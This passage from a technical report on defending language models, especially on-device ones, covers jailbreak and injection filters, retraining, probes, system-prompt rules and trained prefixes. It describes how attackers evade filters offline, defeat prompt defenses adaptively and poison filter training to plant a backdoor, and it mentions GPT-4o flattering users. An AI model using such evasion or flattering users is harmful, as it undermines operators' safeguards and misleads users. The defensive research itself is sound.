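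The dedicated detectors did worse on jailbreaks, often blocking harmless requests that were only written in the style of one. Their median false positive rate on these requests was 50%, compared with 14% for the general-purpose models. The most sensitive detector, Lakera Guard, caught 95% of the attacks but also blocked 82% of the harmless imitations. Some operators may not mind, since few ordinary users write prompts that look like jailbreaks, but this would be a bigger problem for a game or creative writing app, whose users constantly ask the model to play a role.

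The dedicated filters did better on prompt injection. PIGuard caught 92% of the injections with a false positive rate of 0.3%, while no general-purpose model caught more than 69%. The comparison is a little unfair, since the general-purpose models were told to look for harm rather than injections. When requests were drawn as pictures out of text characters, 17 of the 19 systems caught fewer than half. Waibl and colleagues left out attacks that unfold over several turns and attacks that a program refines against a particular target, so the results probably overstate how well the filters work.

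Most guards need retraining before they can handle a new kind of harm. gpt-oss-safeguard instead reads a policy written by the operator, who can change the filter by editing that policy. OpenAI's *Introducing gpt-oss-safeguard* recommends this approach for harms that are still evolving and for cases where speed matters less. The smaller version fits on a GPU with 16 gigabytes of memory, TechInformed reports, but using it to check everything can take too much computing power. It suits a hospital with its own server better than a phone. YuFeng-XGuard also accepts custom categories, according to *TRACE*, and its small version would fit on a phone.

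### How quickly a filter goes out of date

The best evidence on how filters age comes from *JailbreaksOverTime* (Piet, Chow and colleagues, 2025), which uses 3,900 jailbreaks and 19,650 harmless prompts dated from February to December 2023. Most of the jailbreaks came from archived copies of JailbreakChat, a website where people posted jailbreaks and voted on them. For each day, the researchers drew ten of these at random. Half the time they favored those with the most votes, to imitate novices who use well-known jailbreaks, and half the time those gaining votes fastest, to imitate experienced users who follow trends. They attached a different harmful request to each jailbreak. Another 900 jailbreaks came from forums and prompt-sharing sites, and the harmless prompts came from a public collection of real chatbot conversations.

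The researchers then used the first month of data to train a detector built on a Llama model with 3 billion weights, and left the detector unchanged for the other nine months. Its miss rate rose from 0.2% to 5.5%. The increase was gradual because new jailbreaks tended to resemble slightly older ones.

Because this drift was gradual, the researchers could keep the detector current by training it on its own labels. Each week the current detector labeled all of that week's prompts, and the researchers added them to the training data as if the labels were correct. They then trained a new detector on everything collected so far and used it for the following week. With the threshold set for a false positive rate of 0.1%, weekly retraining cut the average miss rate from about 4% to 0.3%. Retraining on the true labels also gave 0.3%, so human labeling after the first month would have made no measurable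 difference.

Suppose a service receives 1,000,000 prompts a day, of which 1,000 (0.1%) are attacks and 999,000 are harmless. The fixed detector misses 40 attacks a day and the retrained one misses 3. Both raise 999 false alarms a day, because the comparison holds their false positive rate at 0.1%.

Even with the better detector, then, only half of the blocked prompts are attacks. In general, if a share $\pi$ of prompts are attacks, the filter catches a share $t$ of them, and its false positive rate is $f$, the share of blocked prompts that really are attacks is

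$$\frac{\pi t}{\pi t + (1-\pi) f} = \frac{0.001 \times 0.997}{0.001 \times 0.997 + 0.999 \times 0.001} \approx 50\%$$

This could also undermine the retraining. About 17% of the prompts in Piet and colleagues' data were jailbreaks, so at the same threshold, more than 99% of the prompts labeled as jailbreaks would have been labeled correctly. On the imaginary service, though, half of the prompts newly labeled as jailbreaks in the training data would be harmless, and the next detector would learn to block more prompts like them. The operator could use a stricter threshold for training labels than for blocking, or pay people to check what the filter flags. Checking about 2,000 flagged prompts a day at 30 seconds each would take about 17 hours.

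Retraining also helped little in some of the study's tests. When the researchers trained the first detector on one week of data instead of a month, its successors could no longer reach a false positive rate of 0.1%. At a rate of 1%, they missed slightly more attacks than a detector that never changed. To save money, the researchers also tried retraining only on the prompts the detector classified with the least confidence, but this made it no better than the unchanged detector.

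Retraining a filter on its own labels may work poorly on phones, which need small models. At a false positive rate of 1%, TinyLlama, a model about a third of the size, missed 6.5% of attacks without retraining, 5.4% after retraining on its own labels, and only 0.3% after retraining on true labels. A phone maker could instead have a large model on a server label the data for the small filter.

The data come from a time when jailbreaks were mostly long, handwritten prompts that people copied from one another. The 3,000 prompts from JailbreakChat came from 76 templates, so an average template appeared about 40 times with different requests attached. This repetition is realistic, but it made the jailbreaks easier for the retrained detector to catch. The study also assumed that attackers didn't know about the detector and so never tried to get around it. The 0.3% miss rate therefore applies to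 people who reuse jailbreaks, not to determined attackers who write them to get past a particular filter.

### Finding attacks the filter has never seen

A detector that labels its own training data can't learn from an attack it misclassifies as harmless, so Piet and colleagues built a second system, active monitoring, which looks for the effects of jailbreaks.

The system starts with prompts that have already drawn a harmful answer from the model. A language model splits each prompt into the harmful request and the text around it. The system then puts ten other harmful requests, each from a different category of harm, into the same surrounding text and gives the resulting prompts to a model. If the answers are harmful in at least five categories, the surrounding text is probably a jailbreak that works for many kinds of harmful requests. If the model refuses the substitutes, the original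 answer was more likely an isolated lapse.

Active monitoring caught 95.9% of the jailbreaks that had produced harmful answers, at a false positive rate of 1%. The retrained detector did better on familiar attacks, missing 0.2% of all jailbreaks at that rate. Active monitoring did better on two automated attack programs that were absent from the training data. Among the prompts that drew harmful answers, it caught 51% from one program and 79% from the other, while the retrained detector caught 10% and 14%.

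The procedure requires about a dozen extra model calls for every suspicious prompt, so it would be a poor way to check each message on a phone. It makes more sense as a laboratory tool. A phone maker could collect suspected jailbreaks from public forums, test them with the procedure on a server running a copy of the exact model its phones use, and train the filter on the jailbreaks that work.

### Training on a single example

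When a new jailbreak appears, the operator may have only one example to learn from. Peng and colleagues showed in 2024 that one example can be enough. They took one successful example of each of six kinds of attack and had a language model make 1,000 attempts per kind at writing variations for other harmful requests. They then retrained Llama Guard 2, a guard model with 8 billion weights, on the variations and on harmless prompts.

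Averaged over three protected models, the filter cut the success rate of new attacks of the same kinds by 99.6%, and that of altered versions it hadn't seen by 93.6%. When the researchers trained the filter only on copies of the original examples, attacks succeeded about 12% of the time, compared with 1.3% when they used all the variations. The filter refused few additional harmless prompts, but this part of the test was easy because the harmless prompts for training and testing came from the same collection.

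The method is attractive for a frozen model on private devices because it needs very little traffic, and an example posted on a forum would be enough. It is limited more by timing, since somebody has to notice the jailbreak and deliver the new filter before attackers do much harm. Peng and colleagues warn that fast patching alone may be inadequate where a single harmful answer could cause great damage.

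Attackers can also corrupt the training. *Rapid Poison* (Huang, Chang and colleagues, 2026) assumes an attacker can submit jailbreaks to a defender who uses this method, which Anthropic has adopted for some of its safeguards. The attacker hid instructions in the submissions, and these instructions affected the model writing the variations. Eighteen submissions were enough to corrupt 1% of a training set of 6,000 examples.

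In one version of the attack, the retrained filter blocked harmless prompts of a type that the attacker had chosen. When the target was professional law, it blocked 98% of harmless law questions. When the target was a text format, such as multiple-choice questions, the rate reached 100%. The other version planted a backdoor that made the filter miss up to 96% of harmful requests that included a harmless-looking theme the attacker had picked. The backdoor also worked on a filter with only 86 million weights, which is small enough for almost any phone.

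An ordinary test might miss either kind of damage. The filter that blocked law questions would seem to work for most people, and a backdoor has no visible effect until someone uses it. Operators should test each new filter on harmless prompts grouped by subject and format, and compare the results for each group with those from the previous version. This would expose many targeted false alarms, but it wouldn't find a backdoor whose theme the tester doesn't know.

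Screening the submissions helps only partly. When Huang and colleagues had a language model inspect them, it missed 10% of the corrupted ones and rejected 4% of the genuine ones. Writing the variations with a model that Meta had trained to resist prompt injection worked better, reducing false alarms on law questions from 98% to zero. But the researchers used fixed attack templates, and they expect that an attacker who adapted to the new model would do better. An operator that gathers jailbreaks from public forums faces the same problem, because anyone can post there.

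### Filters on large commercial models

The most thoroughly tested filters protect models on company servers. Anthropic's filters have gone through several designs, which Cunningham and colleagues compared by paying people to attack them. The testers tried to extract answers to questions about chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear weapons. An attack counted as a "high-risk" vulnerability if it got reasonably detailed answers to more than five of eight questions.

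| Design | Computing cost, relative to the earlier design | High-risk vulnerabilities found | Refusals of ordinary traffic |
|---|---|---|---|
| Earlier input and output filters | 100% | 13 in 695,000 attempts | 0.073% |
| Exchange classifier | 150% | 2 in 226,000 | 0.038% |
| Small classifier, then a larger one | 28% | 5 in 569,000 | 0.036% |
| Probe, then a classifier | 3.5% | 1 in 198,000 | 0.050% |

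In the last design, a probe scores all traffic and passes the most suspicious 5.5% to a separate classifier. The system then combines the two scores to decide whether to block the exchange. This adds only about 1% to the compute needed to run the model, according to Anthropic's *Next generation Constitutional Classifiers*. All three newer designs seem more robust than the earliest, but the testers found too few vulnerabilities to rank the three. The last design improved on the one before it mainly by using less compute, which matters even more on a phone than on a server.

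Alfano, Stein and colleagues (2026), in *Monitoring Activations for Real-Time Detection of Cyber Misuse*, trained a newer probe to detect cyberattacks by reading the layers of Beam, a Reflection AI model with 501 billion weights. The probe has only about 350,000. It carries information forward from earlier tokens, so its score depends on the conversation as well as the current word. In long sessions where an AI agent used software tools, the probe detected 93.1% of harmful passages, compared with 72.7% for Kimi K3, a large language model that read the text instead. The researchers set both thresholds to flag at most 5% of harmless sessions in a deliberately difficult validation set. The probe flagged 0.56% of ordinary coding sessions.

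The researchers then replayed attacks that had succeeded against Beam. Of all the recorded attempts, 8.27% had succeeded without the probe, and only 0.56% would have succeeded undetected with it. But at least one attack still got through for 16 of the 88 harmful goals, down from 77. The attack program had never faced the probe, so it couldn't have learned to avoid it. As with Piet and colleagues' detector, the result shows how well the probe handles existing attacks, and adaptive attackers would presumably succeed more often.

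The probe reduced the amount of text the system could generate by only 4.8% on four GPUs serving 64 users, or by 0.6% when it had a fifth GPU to itself. A probe with 350,000 weights would take up less than a megabyte, compared with hundreds of megabytes for a small guard model, so storage wouldn't be an obstacle on a phone. Training one well would be harder, since Alfano and colleagues used more than a million labeled passages and accuracy was still improving when they ran out of data.

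### Keeping a filter current on private devices

A company that runs a model on its own servers can train filters on what its users type. When the model runs on a phone that keeps no record of prompts, as with Google's AICore, the company would have no user prompts for weekly retraining like that in Piet and colleagues' study.

The vendor can fill part of the gap with public jailbreaks and with attacks it generates against a copy of its own model. Alfano and colleagues produced about a third of their training conversations with an automated attacker, but their probe performed worse on real deployment data than on these synthetic conversations at the same thresholds. A phone filter trained only on synthetic data will therefore probably do worse in use than in the laboratory, and the vendor may not find out.

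The vendor also lacks harmless prompts, which it needs to set the filter's threshold. Public collections contain chatbot prompts, and people may use a phone's writing tools quite differently. If the real false positive rate is 1% instead of 0.1%, the vendor will learn this mainly from complaints. One reasonable compromise is to let users report a wrongful block and choose whether to include the prompt. These reports would show which harmless prompts cause trouble, but they would reveal little about attacks, since attackers who get past the filter have no reason to report it.

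The second difficulty is keeping the filter secret. An attacker who probes a filter on a company's server has to send each attempt to that company, which can notice the pattern and close the account. An attacker with a copy of a phone's filter can test unlimited variations on their own computer without the company seeing the failed attempts. Any attack that gets past the filter then threatens every other phone with the same version. If a product uses Llama Guard or Qwen3Guard unchanged, the attacker doesn't need to extract the filter from a device, because anyone can download it.

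Updates could even help attackers. Someone with both the old and new versions of a filter can look for prompts that only the new version blocks, and these would point to the attacks the vendor has just learned about. Those attacks would still work on every device without the update.

An operator can make copying less useful by retraining a public guard on private data, or by running an additional filter on a server when the device is online. The server filter would stay hidden, but it would have to read the user's prompts, which gives up some of the privacy that led people to choose an on-device model. Neither measure helps against users who run the weights themselves and delete the filter.

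### What a filter adds to the model's own refusals

Suppose that a certain kind of attack defeats the bare model 20% of the time and that the filter misses 5% of such attacks. It is tempting to multiply the two and conclude that 1% get through. That is correct only if the filter is no worse at recognizing the attacks that defeat the model than at recognizing the rest. The general rule is

$$P(\text{both fail}) = P(\text{model fails}) \times P(\text{filter misses} \mid \text{model fails})$$

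If the failures are independent, the last term is 5% and 1% of all attacks get through. In the worst case, every attack that the filter misses also defeats the model, so the filter misses a quarter of the attacks that defeat the model, and 5% of all attacks get through. The difference grows when an attacker makes 20 independent attempts, since the chance of at least one success is $1-(1-q)^{20}$, where $q$ is the joint failure rate.

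| Filter's miss rate on attacks that defeat the model | Joint failure per attempt | Chance of a success in 20 attempts |
|---|---|---|
| No filter | 20% | 98.8% |
| 5% (independent failures) | 1% | 18.2% |
| 15% | 3% | 45.6% |
| 25% (every missed attack defeats the model) | 5% | 64.2% |

An attack with an unusual disguise may fool both a filter and the model it protects, because many filters are themselves language models, sometimes from the same family as the protected model, and language models tend to represent text in similar ways. Filters that work differently should miss fewer of the same attacks. Cunningham and colleagues found that the scores of a probe and a separate classifier on jailbreak attempts agreed less closely than the scores of two separate classifiers. Combining the probe with a classifier also stopped more attacks than combining the two classifiers. They tested pairs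 of filters, but an operator could apply the same idea by choosing a filter from a different model family than the protected model.

Operators can measure the correlation between model and filter failures by running the same attacks on the bare model and through the filter, then counting how many beat both. With 1,000 different attacks, a joint failure rate of 1% would produce about 10 successes and a rate of 5% about 50, a difference that is easy to detect.

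The calculation changes if the attacker has a copy of the filter. A filter normally gives the same result for the same prompt, so the attacker can search offline for prompts that pass and send only those. The filter then no longer reduces the chance of success. If the failures are independent, each attempt has a 20% chance of defeating the model, and at least one of 20 attempts with different prompts that pass the filter will succeed 98.8% of the time. If the failures are perfectly correlated in the way described above, the first attempt succeeds. For a filter that attackers can copy, the operator should therefore also test the model without the filter and treat that result as the level of protection against anyone willing to search offline.

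## Changing the system prompt

When a filter misses an attack, the model may still refuse, and the operator can sometimes make a refusal more likely by changing the system prompt. The patch is usually a sentence or two. For example, the maker of a homework app might find that its model explains how to make toxic gas when the request is part of a story. The maker could add: "Never explain how to make a toxic gas, even in a story or a translation. You may warn people which cleaning products not to mix."

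The model processes this rule together with the user's text, so the rule affects the probability of every token in the answer. Markers in the input separate the operator's text from the user's, and developers train models to give the operator's text priority. Apple tells app developers that its on-device model gives instructions priority over prompts, in documentation that CyCraft's *A First Look* quotes. But this priority is a trained tendency, like the tendency to refuse, and no separate software enforces it.

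### Speed and cost

A prompt patch is the quickest fix because nobody has to collect data or train anything. An engineer can write a rule in minutes, and an app that fetches its prompt from a server can start using it the same day. In April 2025, an update made OpenAI's GPT-4o flatter ChatGPT users excessively. OpenAI first changed the system prompt, which had told the model to adapt to the user's tone and preferences, according to an employee's post that Willison (2025) quotes. The new prompt apparently wasn't enough, since OpenAI also began rolling back the update on April 28, three days after releasing it (OpenAI, *Expanding on what we missed with sycophancy*, 2025). An operator with frozen weights may have no better version to go back to.

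The rule takes up part of the context window. Apple's *TN3193*, a technical note for developers, puts a token at roughly three to four characters in English, so the toxic gas rule needs 32 to 43 tokens. That is about 1% of the 4,096 tokens available to Apple's on-device model, but 20 rules of the same length would fill 16–21%. InfoQ's *Apple Improves Context Window Management for its Foundation Models* (2026) explains that the instructions, the user's prompts and the model's answers all share this window. A new rule can therefore make a long conversation overflow when it used to just fit, and a reply in the Apple forum thread *On-device model capabilities, limits, and versioning* warns that apps have to handle any overflow themselves.

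The model also has to read the rules before it can begin its answer. On a phone that reads 1,000 tokens a second, those 20 rules would delay the first word by 0.6 to 0.9 seconds. If the prompt never changes, the software can save the intermediate results and reuse them, though this uses some memory. One short rule adds little time. In *Patching LLMs Like Software* (Arif, Murugesan and colleagues, 2025), a trained prefix that took up 50 token positions added 2.5% to the running time of a model with 7 billion weights on server GPUs, and a written rule of the same length should add about the same.

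### Writing and testing a rule

The engineer should first describe the failure precisely enough to test, as in "the model gives instructions for toxic gas when the request is part of a story" rather than "the model is unsafe." The engineer should also check whether something in the current prompt causes the failure, as with GPT-4o, because deleting a line adds no tokens.

The rule should be short and specify the harm and what the model may still do. Describing the attack in detail is usually a mistake, because the attacker can change the details and people may manage to read the prompt.

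The engineer then runs the same tests with the old and new prompts, collecting several answers to each question and using the same judge throughout. The tests should include the original attack, paraphrases of it, and acceptable requests that resemble it. For the toxic gas rule, a parent might ask which products are dangerous together, or a novelist might want a scene in which a character dies of fumes. A rule rewritten until it passes may work only on the paraphrases used to test it, so it is sensible to save half of them for a final test. The engineer also needs to repeat the tests for older rules, because a new rule can weaken the older ones.

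Finally, the operator gives the prompt a version number and stores it with the test results and the name of the model version. If complaints arrive, the operator can go back to the previous prompt. The same Apple forum thread recommends Apple's Evaluations framework for catching problems when a system update changes the model.

### How much safety instructions help

Many measurements of written safety instructions come from researchers promoting a different defense, who had little reason to write the best instruction they could. Arif and colleagues, for example, compared their trained prefix with a fixed safety instruction. They gave 320 harmful requests to each of three open-weight models, which fine-tuning on ordinary instructions had caused to comply with most such requests. The instruction cut the share of unsafe answers from 68% to 28% for Llama-3-8B, from 68% to 40% for Gemma-2-9B,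 and from 70% to 57% for Mistral-7B.

Results were worse when the requests came with jailbreaks. *AlcaTRAz* (Reš, Kaška et al., 2026) tested Goal Prioritization, a published system prompt that tells the model to put safety before helpfulness, on 33 open-weight models with 0.5 to 35 billion weights, using 22 kinds of attack. A judge model scored each answer from 0 (refusal) to 10 (full compliance). With the prompt, the share of answers scoring 0–2 rose from 6% to 32%, but the share scoring 8–10 also rose, from 50% to 55%, while the share in between fell from 44% to 13%. An operator who counted only refusals would have concluded that the prompt worked. The prompt also made the models less useful, lowering the average score for their answers to ordinary questions from Quora from 8.6 to 5.7 out of 10.

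An operator can also put an example of a refusal in the prompt. Helm, Liu and Yang (2026), in *Jailbreak susceptibility prediction and mitigation via the behavioral geometry of models*, added one example to each model's prompt, chosen as the best of 220 for that model. The share of harmless prompts the models answered fell from 73% to 41% according to one judge and from 68% to 47% according to another. On new attacks, the drop in successful jailbreaks was only about as large as the rise in wrongful refusals.

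Wording can still make a large difference. Helm and colleagues also tried 100 system prompts on Gemma-3-4B, which is about the size of models that run on phones, and the attack success rate ranged from 22% to 80%. Testing several versions of a rule is therefore worthwhile.

The security company CyCraft used Apple's own model to test the advice to put key words in capitals. In a June 2025 beta version, the model and its filters together blocked 70.4% of 196 prompt injections when the rules were written normally and 76.0% when key words were in capitals. The difference of 11 blocked attempts could be partly luck. Another language model rewrote the rules to add the capitals, so it may have changed more than the capitalization.

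The largest reported gains come from SplxAI (later renamed SPLX), a company that sells prompt hardening. *We Broke Kimi K2, the New Open Model, in Minutes* (2025) and *Deepseek-V3.1 AI Red Teaming* (2025) compare results with no system prompt, a basic one of the kind many businesses use, and one rewritten by the company's tool. Higher scores are better. "Security" includes jailbreaks and data theft, and "safety" includes harmful content and privacy violations.

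| Model | Score | No prompt | Basic prompt | Hardened prompt |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Kimi K2 | Security | 1.6% | 44.6% | 59.5% |
| Kimi K2 | Safety | 4.5% | 65.1% | 82.7% |
| DeepSeek-V3.1 | Security | 50.4% | 41.1% | 72.6% |
| DeepSeek-V3.1 | Safety | 12.3% | 90.4% | 98.5% |

In three of the four rows, the basic prompt accounts for most of the improvement. The fourth, DeepSeek's security score, fell with the basic prompt. SPLX attributes this to a wider set of tests in that condition, so the columns aren't strictly comparable. The hardening tool also rewrites prompts in response to failures in earlier tests, so the final scores could be too high if the last round used similar attacks. The Kimi article claims that Claude 4 without a prompt was safer than the hardened Kimi, which contradicts its own table (39.7% for Claude and 82.7% for Kimi). The results are good evidence for including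 some safety instructions, but weaker evidence for buying a hardened prompt.

### Defensive text found by a program

Researchers can have a program search for the text that works best instead of writing a rule themselves. PAT, a 2024 method, trains a string of tokens on both attacks and harmless prompts and puts it before the user's text. RPO, also from 2024, alternates between improving an attack and improving a string that defeats it, then puts that string after the user's text. An operator can paste either string into a prompt, but the search requires access to the weights.

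*Dynamic Deep Prompt Optimization for Defending Against Jailbreak Attacks on LLMs* (Obidov, Yu and colleagues, 2026) retested both methods on five open-weight models. The tests used 230 plain harmful requests, 230 prompts for each of eight kinds of jailbreak, and 500 harmless prompts that sound harmful, such as one from a student who has "bombed" a test.

| Model | Attack success: no defense | PAT | RPO | Harmless prompts answered: no defense | PAT | RPO |
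|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama-3-8B | 6.8% | 5.7% | 2.6% | 94% | 76% | 71% |
| Llama-2-7B | 9.6% | 8.7% | 3.5% | 69% | 68% | 70% |
| Vicuna-13B | 35.4% | 21.3% | 3.0% | 91% | 79% | 12% |
| DeepSeek-7B | 59.5% | 62.1% | 58.0% | 91% | 87% | 98% |
| OpenChat-7B | 71.2% | 69.3% | 71.4% | 96% | 96% | 89% |

RPO seems to have protected Vicuna mainly by making it much less capable. Vicuna's accuracy on a general-knowledge test with four options per question fell from 55% to 26%, about what guessing would achieve. Neither method helped the two most vulnerable models much. On OpenChat, PAT cut the success rate of plain harmful requests from 63% to 26%, but handwritten jailbreaks still succeeded 94% of the time. Arif and colleagues mainly tested plain requests, which may be why their simple instruction looked better. Obidov and colleagues were introducing a rival method, so they may not have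 gotten the best possible results from PAT and RPO.

### Attackers who adapt to the rule

A rule in the system prompt and an attack on it are both text in the same input, and the model's answer depends on both. The attacker can keep rewriting the attack until it overrides the rule, which stays the same until the operator changes it. *The Attacker Moves Second* (2025) reports that when developers first added short instructions to switch off a feature, attackers soon learned to add instructions that switched it back on.

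The same study tested two newer defenses against prompt injection. Spotlighting marks the trusted text with special delimiters, and Prompt Sandwiching repeats the user's request after the untrusted material. The fixed attacks in a standard benchmark succeeded as little as 1% of the time. When a program searched for attacks that worked against each defense, more than 95% succeeded. Human testers also found 265 successful attacks on Spotlighting and 178 on Prompt Sandwiching. Reš and colleagues used only fixed attacks, so a determined attacker would probably do even better against Goal Prioritization than their results suggest.

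System prompts often leak, and attackers can adapt more easily if they know the rule. Willison could compare ChatGPT's prompts from before and after the flattery fix because a well-known jailbreaker had extracted both. Comparing two prompts, like comparing two versions of a filter, shows what the operator has just tried to fix.

### Too many rules

Operators tend to accumulate rules because adding one is easy. *Prompt Design at Scale* (Eliav, 2026) gave five models between 10 and 160 rules at once, such as required words and paragraph counts, and checked their answers with a program. With 80 rules, no model produced an answer that obeyed them all.

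That sounds worse for safety than it is. If a model follows each of $N$ rules with probability $q$, and the failures are independent, the chance that it follows all of them is

$$q^{N} = 0.95^{80} \approx 1.7\%$$

A model could therefore follow each rule 95% of the time and still almost never follow all of them in one answer. But a safety patch works if the model follows the one rule that applies. In *Instruction Capacity* (Kutomanov, 2026), OpenAI's GPT-4o mini could handle about 37 or 38 rules before its accuracy on each fell below 95%. Those rules only required replacing one word with another, whereas safety rules require judgment, so the limit for them could be much lower. However, many safety rules are prohibitions, and Kutomanov cites experiments by Mittal in which the model followed prohibitions almost as well when it also had a demanding task to do.

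Rules can also conflict. *Boosting Instruction Following at Scale* (Elder, Duesterwald and Muthusamy, 2025) found that models follow instructions less reliably as the number of instructions rises, and that growing tension between them is an important reason. A hospital's chatbot might have one rule to answer every question from a nurse and another never to discuss lethal doses, and a nurse's question about a maximum safe dose could trigger both.

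Small models probably do worse. None of Eliav's models was small enough for a phone, but Kutomanov describes a study by Wang and Sun in which a model's size predicted how well it kept track of information that changed repeatedly, while the length of its context window did not. Accuracy also falls in long conversations. In SEQUOR, a 2026 test that Kutomanov also reviews, accuracy on even a single instruction fell by more than 11% over 50 turns. Repeating the rules at the end of the input can help, but on a phone this uses up the context window twice as fast. Moving rules from the system prompt to the user's turn isn't a reliable alternative, since with 160 rules it helped some of Eliav's models and hurt others.

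### When a prompt patch is enough

A prompt patch can be a lasting fix when the failure is mild and nobody is trying to cause it, such as excessive flattery or a homework app drifting into medical advice. A patch also makes sense against straightforward harmful requests from ordinary users, provided the model still answers similar harmless ones. Suppose a service receives 1,000,000 prompts a day, of which 1,000 are attacks. A rule that cuts the attacks' success rate from 50% to 30% prevents 200 harmful answers a day. If it also makes the model refuse an additional 1% of the harmless prompts, it causes nearly 10,000 wrongful refusals a day, or about 50 for every harmful answer it prevents.

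A new rule in the system prompt only delays people who keep trying, because an attack that still works 30% of the time will soon succeed. The operator should still add a tested rule on the first day, since it may stop people who copy the published jailbreak without changing it. The operator should use the delay to train a filter or prepare a more thorough fix. If one harmful answer could do great damage, the operator should switch off the affected feature until that fix is ready.

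The patch also works only where the operator's prompt is in place. On a phone whose apps share one model, a rule in the homework app's prompt doesn't affect the other apps, whose developers write their own instructions. Anyone running an open-weight model on their own computer can delete the prompt. In SPLX's tests, Kimi K2 scored 4.5% on safety without a system prompt, which suggests how a model might behave once the prompt is deleted.

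Once a filter or other fix is working, the operator should rerun the tests without the system prompt rule. If the results are just as good, the operator can delete the rule, which frees space in the context window and leaves one less instruction that could conflict with the next patch.

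## Adding a trained prefix or adapter

A program that searches for defensive text can choose only from the model's existing tokens. An operator with a copy of the weights can instead train a prefix, which goes before the user's text, or an adapter, which loads beside the weights. Neither changes the original weights, so the operator can undo the fix by removing a file.

### How the two methods work

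A model first converts each token into a list of numbers called an embedding. In Llama-2-7B, each embedding contains 4,096 numbers and the vocabulary has 32,000 tokens. A written rule of 50 tokens therefore becomes 50 rows, and each row must be one of the 32,000 token embeddings. A learned prefix of the same length also has 50 rows, but training can set every number in them to any value. The model receives the prefix $P$ followed by the embeddings $E_x$ of the user's input $x$, written as $[P; E_x]$.

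To train the prefix, the developer collects inputs with good answers $y$ and looks for the $P$ that makes those answers most probable:

$$P^* = \arg\min_{P}\ -\sum_{(x,y)} \log p\big(y \mid [P; E_x];\ \theta\big)$$

The weights $\theta$ appear in the formula but stay fixed. For each batch of examples, the training program calculates how a small change to each number in $P$ would affect the probability of the answers, then adjusts each number slightly in the direction that raises that probability.

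LoRA, short for low-rank adaptation, changes the calculation inside the layers. A layer repeatedly multiplies a list of numbers $h$ by a matrix of weights $W$, and LoRA adds the product of two much smaller matrices:

$$(W + BA)h = Wh + BAh = Wh + \sum_{i=1}^{r} b_i\,(a_i \cdot h)$$

If $W$ has 4,096 rows and columns, it contains 16.8 million numbers. With a rank $r$ of 16, $A$ has 16 rows and $B$ has 16 columns, so together they contain 131,072 numbers, or 0.8% as many. In the sum on the right, each row $a_i$ of $A$ picks out one pattern in $h$, and the adapter adds the matching column $b_i$ of $B$ to the layer's output in proportion to how strongly that pattern is present. When none of the 16 patterns is present, the output doesn't change.

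The software that runs the model must accept vectors in place of tokens to load a prefix, and perform extra multiplications inside the layers to load a LoRA adapter. A text-only interface allows neither, because users can't enter vectors that don't correspond to tokens or change the computation inside the layers. Standard software for open-weight models supports both, but an app developer using a phone's built-in model depends on the vendor, as with probes. Training a prefix or adapter also requires a copy of the weights, because the training program has to trace the effect of each change through every layer.

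A prefix or adapter also works only with the weights it was made for. The same numbers have a different effect in a model with different weights, and a prefix won't fit a model whose embeddings have a different length.

### Training a safety patch

Arif and colleagues call their use of a learned prefix "safety policy patching." It requires a safer model for the deployed model to imitate. The safer model could be a newer release or another company's model, and the developer needs only its answers, not its weights.

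Training has two stages. In the first, the safer model answers a set of prompts, always choosing its most probable next token, and the program adjusts the prefix so that the old model gives the same answers. The prefix starts as the embeddings of a short instruction to be safe. With a prefix that started this way, Llama-2-7B gave no toxic answers to 82% of a set of provocative prompts, compared with 34% when the prefix started from random numbers.

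The second stage is direct preference optimization, which trains on pairs of answers. For each prompt, the preferred answer $y_w$ comes from the safer model and the rejected answer $y_l$ from the old one. With $\pi$ for the old model's probabilities and $\pi^+$ for its probabilities with the prefix, the program minimizes

$$-\log \sigma\!\left(\beta\left[\log\frac{\pi^+(y_w \mid x)}{\pi(y_w \mid x)} - \log\frac{\pi^+(y_l \mid x)}{\pi(y_l \mid x)}\right]\right)$$

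averaged over all pairs. The function $\sigma$ maps any number to a value between 0 and 1, and $\beta$ controls the strength of the preference. Suppose that the prefix makes the safe answer twice as probable as before and the unsafe one half as probable. The bracket is then $\ln 2 + \ln 2$, or 1.39. With $\beta = 0.1$, the loss falls from 0.693 to 0.626, and it keeps falling as the gap widens.

Before this stage, the researchers removed pairs in which the safer model's answer was itself unsafe or the two answers were about equally bad. For toxicity, they kept a pair only if an automatic scorer rated the preferred answer no higher than 0.5 out of 1 and the two scores differed by more than 0.3. For harmful requests, they kept a pair only if Llama Guard 3 labeled the preferred answer safe and the rejected one unsafe.

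Reducing toxicity while keeping the text fluent required both stages. Imitation alone produced fluent text that was almost as toxic as before, and the model favored the safe answer in each pair no more often than chance. Preference training alone cut toxicity but badly damaged the writing.

The whole process took about 1.7 hours of GPU time and 1,079 examples for one model. The safer version of Llama-2-7B had taken about 96 GPU hours and 24,576 pairs to make, so the patch needs little compute mainly because someone else had already trained the safer model. But one safer model can help to patch several others. Arif and colleagues patched Llama-2 with answers from Aya-23, a model from a different developer, and the result was less toxic than when they used Llama-2's own detoxified version. A phone maker with four old models in use could therefore generate the safe answers once, though it would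 still have to train four prefixes.

### Size, speed and toxicity

A prefix with 50 rows of 4,096 numbers contains 204,800 numbers, which is 0.003% of the number of weights in Llama-2-7B. At 16 bits each, they take up about 0.4 megabytes. Arif and colleagues report a file size of 4.71 megabytes without explaining the difference, so the file may contain other data too. Both sizes are small compared with an Apple adapter, which takes up 160 megabytes.

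The researchers also trained LoRA adapters on the same toxicity data. The sizes in the table assume 16 bits per number.

| Method | Trained numbers | Size | Added running time | Reduction in toxicity |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| LoRA, rank 16 | 40 million | 80 MB | 24% | 73.08% |
| LoRA, rank 1 | 2.5 million | 5 MB | 22.5% | 69.23% |
| Prefix, 50 rows | 0.2 million | 0.4 MB | 2.5% | 69.23% |

The prefix did almost as well as the larger adapter and added only about a tenth as much running time. The rank-1 adapter has one-sixteenth as many parameters as the larger one but was nearly as slow, so most of the delay probably comes from the extra steps in each layer rather than the amount of arithmetic. An operator can avoid the delay by adding $BA$ to $W$ once and storing the result, but this requires installing a complete new copy of the model.

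Like a written rule, the prefix takes up space in the context window and delays the first word of the response. Apple measured about 0.6 milliseconds per prompt token on an iPhone 15 Pro, so a 50-row prefix would add about 30 milliseconds. A longer prefix can work better. The toxicity score fell from 0.28 with 10 rows to about 0.24 with 50 and 0.14 with 100.

The comparison measured toxicity, so it doesn't show whether a prefix or LoRA resists jailbreaks better. The researchers gave the models the beginnings of texts that tend to lead to abusive language, let the models continue them, and averaged the worst toxicity scores from each prompt. The prompts weren't attempts to get past a refusal, and the unpatched models had no refusal training.

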